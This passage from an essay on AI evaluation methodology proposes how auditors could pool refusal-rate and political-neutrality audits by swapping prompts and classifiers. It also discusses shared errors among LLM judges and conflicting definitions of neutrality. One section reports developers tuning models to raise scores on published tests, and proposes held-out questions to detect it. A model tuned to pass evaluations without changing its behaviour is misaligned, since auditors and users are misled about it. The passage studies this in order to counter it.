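Three auditors would agree on ten dated model versions. Each would contribute 200 prompts, along with any system prompt, and a classifier with its exact instructions. They would send all 600 prompts to every model twice in the same week, which gives 12,000 answers. Each classifier would label every answer. This would give each model nine refusal rates, one for each combination of prompt set and classifier.

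A smaller version with two auditors and two models shows how to read the results. The table gives the difference in refusal rate between models X and Y, in percentage points. The figures are invented.

| | A's classifier | B's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A's prompts | +10 | +4 |
| B's prompts | +2 | −5 |

Without the swap, readers would see only A's own result, +10, and B's own result, −5, which differ by 15 points and put the models in opposite orders. Replacing A's classifier with B's lowers the result by 6 points on A's prompts and 7 on B's. Replacing A's prompts with B's lowers it by 8 points with A's classifier and 9 with B's. On average, the prompts therefore account for 8.5 of the 15 points and the classifiers for 6.5.

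Auditors could also separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the system prompt by sending each set of questions with each system prompt, which would triple the number of answers. Swapping classifiers costs much less because it needs no new answers from the models, so auditors who can't afford the whole exercise could start by exchanging the answers they already have.

Government institutes have tried parts of this. In a pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, members tested a model and concluded that small differences in method can greatly affect results. According to NIST, they used two software platforms and documented their methods so they could be compared. Because they tested only one model, they couldn't learn whether the differences would change a ranking.

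A later exercise, described in Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, came closer. Singapore ran safety tests in ten languages, and the other members checked the automated labels in the languages they knew. Australia also reran the tests in Mandarin, and Japan reran them in Japanese, to see whether the technical set-up affected the results. The members varied who ran the tests and who labelled the answers, but they didn't exchange complete sets of prompts and classifiers.

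The proposed swap has limits too. Three auditors are enough to explain a particular disagreement, but too few to estimate the usual size of an interaction precisely. Some combinations make no sense; for example, a classifier that reads "agree" or "disagree" can't grade an essay. Auditors with very different tests would first have to agree on what they are trying to measure.

### No election result

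Jackman could compare the polls with an election result, but auditors have no equivalent. Requiring house effects to sum to zero doesn't provide one, because it only defines the average auditor as unbiased. In the first version of the example, this requirement gives P a refusal rate of 30%. The rate would be 20% if A's level were correct and 45% if B's were. The published scores fit all three rates equally well.

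Errors that all the auditors share can do more damage to a ranking of AI models than a constant shared error does to a polling trend, because they may affect only one model. Suppose all three auditors' classifiers miss so many of Q's indirect refusals that its score is always 15 points too low. The three sets of results would still be consistent with each other, but Q would appear to refuse least often when it actually refuses most often.

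Language models used as judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula used earlier for repeated runs, the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges.

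In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and judges that differed in model family, prompt style or training still shared errors. Auditors may differ more than these judges did, because they also write their own questions. But many auditors use judges from the same few developers, so five who agree may provide much less evidence than five independent ones.

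More data can't replace the missing anchor. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that prefer elaborate answers. If such an answer wins, it may be better, or the judge may just like elaboration. When each answer has its own unknown quality, comparisons alone can't show how much each explanation contributes, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't change this. A statistical correction works only by assuming that elaboration is unrelated to quality. On a set of summaries in which the longer ones tended to be better, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries identified from 52% to 43%.

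The researchers found two ways to supply the missing information. One is to collect a few dozen trusted labels, which can show whether a correction is likely to help. The other is to give the judge the same content in a short and an elaborate version, so that any consistent preference must come from the judge.

Auditors of refusals could adapt both ideas. They could write a shared set of answers containing plain refusals, changes of subject and partial help in each model's typical style, have people label the answers, and run them through every classifier. This would anchor the labelling step, at least for answers on which people agree, but it wouldn't show which prompts to use. Political slant is harder to anchor because people with different politics may disagree about the labels.

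### Developers who train towards the tests

Unlike voters in an opinion poll, AI models can be prepared for an audit. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, note that AI companies have tuned their models against various evaluations of neutrality since the White House order of July 2025. This tuning may make a model more even-handed in general, or it may do little more than raise its scores on those evaluations.

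Pooling reduces the effect of such training but doesn't remove it. In the first version of the example, suppose P's developer trains it on A's published questions, and its score there falls from 20 to 10 while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same. The formula would then put Q 16.7 points above P instead of 10, and R 8.3 points above instead of 5. If the developer trained P on all three tests, the scores might fit together perfectly and show no sign of the training.

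An auditor can check whether a model has learned the published questions by holding back some of the same kind and comparing the model's results on the two sets. A model that does much better on the published questions has probably learned them. Secret questions make it harder for outsiders to check the audit, so auditors should publish them after use and write new ones for the next edition. They should also keep some old questions so that results can be compared across editions.

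### Different definitions of neutrality

Unlike pollsters, who broadly agree on what they are trying to predict, auditors of political neutrality often disagree about what they are trying to measure. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) lists eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with its own trade-offs. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), they include refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views and offering users a range of systems with different leanings. A model that declines every political question does perfectly if neutrality is judged by refusal, but fails completely if it is judged by whether the model presents several views.

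Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue while keeping their approval about equal. They asked 7,434 Americans to state their own positions and rate answers on 20 issues. An answer that gave each side a short paragraph was usually the best by this definition. The researchers point out that a refusal might have no perceived slant and still do badly, because neither side finds it satisfying. The reader ratings by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer measure perceived slant, so they don't measure neutrality in this sense.

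Hall also defends a standard that can conflict with both. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, he argues that a model should represent all sides of a contested issue but be decisive when the evidence clearly favours one. (Hall advises Forum AI, which is building such evaluations.) If one party's voters reject the evidence, they may see a decisive answer as slanted, and few of them may approve of it.

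If one auditor scores models on avoiding political opinions and another scores them on presenting both sides, averaging their scores would hide a disagreement about values. Suppose one model scores 100 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and another model scores 0 and 100. Both average 50, although a user would immediately notice the difference. Partial pooling would make this worse by treating the disagreement as error and pulling the scores together.

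This is a good argument against a single neutrality score, but auditors who use the same definition can still pool their results and publish separate rankings for refusals, perceived slant and balanced approval. Readers can then choose the ranking that matches their own idea of neutrality, or combine several with weights they can see and change.

Research on ability has moved in this direction. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues to give each AI model one score. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* added human results and found that one score was not enough. Most people score almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and little better than chance on very hard science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. The revised index has four scores, each with its own uncertainty.

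Users can also want different things under a single definition. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) uses data from LMArena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, to show that the top models in a single Bradley–Terry ranking can poorly represent a sizeable group of users. For perceived slant, an auditor could publish separate pooled results for Democrats and Republicans, whose ratings differ.

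Separate rankings are less certain because each contains fewer audits. If scores under two definitions are strongly correlated, an analyst can recover some precision by using a model's result under one to help predict its result under the other. A correlation as weak as the one Barmettler found would add almost no precision. Refusal rates would be the easiest measure to start with, because auditors can agree on written rules for borderline answers and check the labels against human readers' judgements.
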